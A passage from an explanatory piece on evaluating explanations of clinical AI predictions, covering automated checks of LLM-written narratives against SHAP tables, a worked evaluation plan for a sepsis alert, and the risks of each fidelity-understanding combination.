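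The reply is to add a third test, which checks the summary against the record. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, automated one for texts based on SHAP tables. One language model writes the text, and a second extracts what it states or implies about each input: its rank in importance, whether it raised or lowered the output, and its value. A program then compares these with the table. The score for each kind of claim is

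number of correct claims ÷ number of claims made

The sentence about lactate and breathing rate scores 2 out of 2 for direction, since both did raise the risk. It scores 0 out of 2 for rank, because it ranks them first and second when they were second and third.

These scores miss two kinds of error. A sentence that said only "lactate was the second most important factor" would be accurate but omit the main reason, so the test should also check whether the summary names the largest contributors. The calculation also skips any input that the model doesn't have, so an invented reason doesn't lower the score. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) partly addresses the second problem by separately counting mentions of protected attributes. These were excluded from training, so any mention of them must come from the language model that wrote the text.

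That paper also warns that language models may reverse contributions that seem counterintuitive. This would be particularly harmful in an audit. If asthma had lowered a patient's predicted risk of death and a narrator "corrected" this to say that asthma had raised it, the text would hide the pneumonia model's most dangerous fault.

Developers can also use the check to correct a text before anyone sees it. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a program lists the errors in rank, direction and value, and a language model turns the list into instructions for the next draft.

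Readability scores can't replace this check. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, generated written explanations of the predicted risk of death in heart failure. The texts scored 0.807 on human-aligned measures, compared with 0.558 for the SHAP output. But the language model also received the patient's clinical notes, which the prediction model did not use, so a text could attribute the prediction to something that appears only in the notes. Such a statement might be true of the patient and useful to a doctor, but it would be a false explanation of the prediction.

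Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues point out that a text that agrees with the table is faithful to the model only if the table is too. Readers can also draw a false conclusion from an accurate text, for example by subtracting a Shapley value. The third test therefore needs a second part, in which clinicians use the display to predict how the model's output would change and evaluators check these predictions by rerunning the model.

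If clinicians' predictions were consistently right, the display would have to be both faithful and understandable on the points tested. The other tests are still needed, mainly because clinicians have time for only a few cases and because wrong predictions would not show whether the error came from the record, the sentence or the reader.

### An evaluation plan for a sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital wants to add explanations to an alert that sounds when a model's output reaches 50%. The screen would show the percentage, the three largest input contributions and one written sentence. A separate record for auditors would contain the log and the contributions of all 22 inputs. The developer has already validated the model at outside hospitals, as Ghassemi and colleagues recommend.

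The plan could start with the descriptive part of the scorecard that Lago and colleagues propose, which covers how the method works, who will use it and for what task, when it is known to fail, and how the developer validated it. No standard sets pass marks for such an alert, so the numbers below are invented. A real developer should set the pass marks before collecting any data.

| | Record | Link between record and display | Display |
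|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2,000 past alerts | The same 2,000 alerts, plus 10 for each clinician | 20 past alerts for each clinician, 6 of them false alarms |
| Participants | An independent auditor, who runs the tests | 2 reviewers and 80 clinicians | 400 emergency doctors and nurses |
| Outcome measures | Reproduced outputs; effect of replacing inputs; detection of a planted shortcut | Errors in sentences; accuracy of clinicians' predictions about the model | Correct decisions on true and false alarms; time taken |
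| Pass criteria | All outputs reproduced; top three contributions include the most influential pair in 90% of alerts; shortcut ranked first in 95% | No errors in 300 sentences; 80% of predictions within 10 points, and clearly better than without the explanation | More correct decisions on false alarms; no loss above 5 points on true ones; at most 15 seconds slower |

To test the record, the auditor first reruns every alert from its log. A program then replaces each pair of inputs with values from similar patients and identifies which replacement lowers the output most. It replaces inputs in pairs because either of two signs may be enough for a model to raise an alert. With 231 pairs for each alert, the test takes 462,000 runs. Finally, the developer trains a copy of the model on data in which the hour of the blood test almost perfectly predicts sepsis, confirms that the copy relies on the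 hour, and checks whether the record shows this reliance.

To check the link, software compares every sentence with the record and withholds any that don't match. Two reviewers then check 300 of the approved sentences by hand to estimate how many errors the software misses. If they find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of approved sentences contain one.

The 80 clinicians then predict what the output would be if one of the patient's findings were normal. Half see the explanation and half see only the percentage. If those who see the explanation predict wrongly because they subtract contributions, the developer could replace "+12" with the recalculated output, such as "46% with a normal lactate".

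To test the display, the plan randomly assigns 200 clinicians to see the explanation and 200 to see the percentage alone. Each clinician decides whether to start antibiotics in a set of cases that includes six false alarms, so each group makes 1,200 decisions on false alarms. Some of these involve patients whose lactate is high because of a seizure. Specialists who know how each case turned out judge which decision was right. If each clinician's answers are only mildly correlated, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 7 percentage points in correct decisions on false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for that gain must exclude zero, and the interval for true alarms must exclude a loss of more than 5 points. The plan reports the results for false and true alarms separately, so another hospital can weight them by its own rate of false alarms.

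Separate results are useful mainly because the hospital should respond differently to each kind of failure, and a single combined score would not show which response is needed. If the record fails, neither the auditor nor the doctor should rely on the explanation. If only the sentences fail, the screen can show the table without them. If the explanation fails only in the trial with clinicians, doctors can see the percentage alone while auditors keep the record.

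The hospital would also have to keep testing after launch. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) recommends logging when and how clinicians use explanations, and letting them flag confusing or misleading ones. The automated tests take little enough effort to repeat after every retraining. A new trial would be worth running if the display changed or the model began to rely on very different inputs.

### How each combination can cause harm

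An explanation can have high or low fidelity, and clinicians can understand or misunderstand what it claims. Each of the four combinations carries its own risk:

| | Clinicians understand the claim | Clinicians misunderstand the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **High fidelity** | True reasons make a wrong output more persuasive | Clinicians act on something the explanation does not claim |
| **Low fidelity** | Clinicians act confidently on false reasons | Clinicians lose time, and auditors get a false record |

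The aim is for explanations to have high fidelity and be well understood, but such explanations may still be unsafe. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, explanations with good evidence of fidelity may have increased agreement with wrong diagnoses. The plan therefore measures decisions on false alarms separately.

Clinicians can misunderstand a faithful explanation, as some of the German participants did with the counterfactuals. In such cases, the problem is in the display. An auditor would find nothing wrong with the record, so only a test with clinicians would catch the problem. The developer could then redesign the screen without changing the model.

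Low fidelity with good understanding is the most dangerous combination because the explanation appears to work. Doctors repeat the sentence about lactate correctly and rate it highly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without helping clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. A doctor who learns of the woman's seizure would discount the lactate and lower her estimate of the risk, although the model had relied mostly on the hour of the blood test. Neither a comprehension test nor a satisfaction survey would reveal this mistake.

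An explanation that is both false and confusing may do less harm at the bedside than one that is false but clear, since doctors will probably learn to ignore it. It still takes time to read during an emergency, and it remains in the log. An auditor who later trusts it could wrongly conclude, for example, that the model had relied on lactate, and leave the real fault uncorrected.
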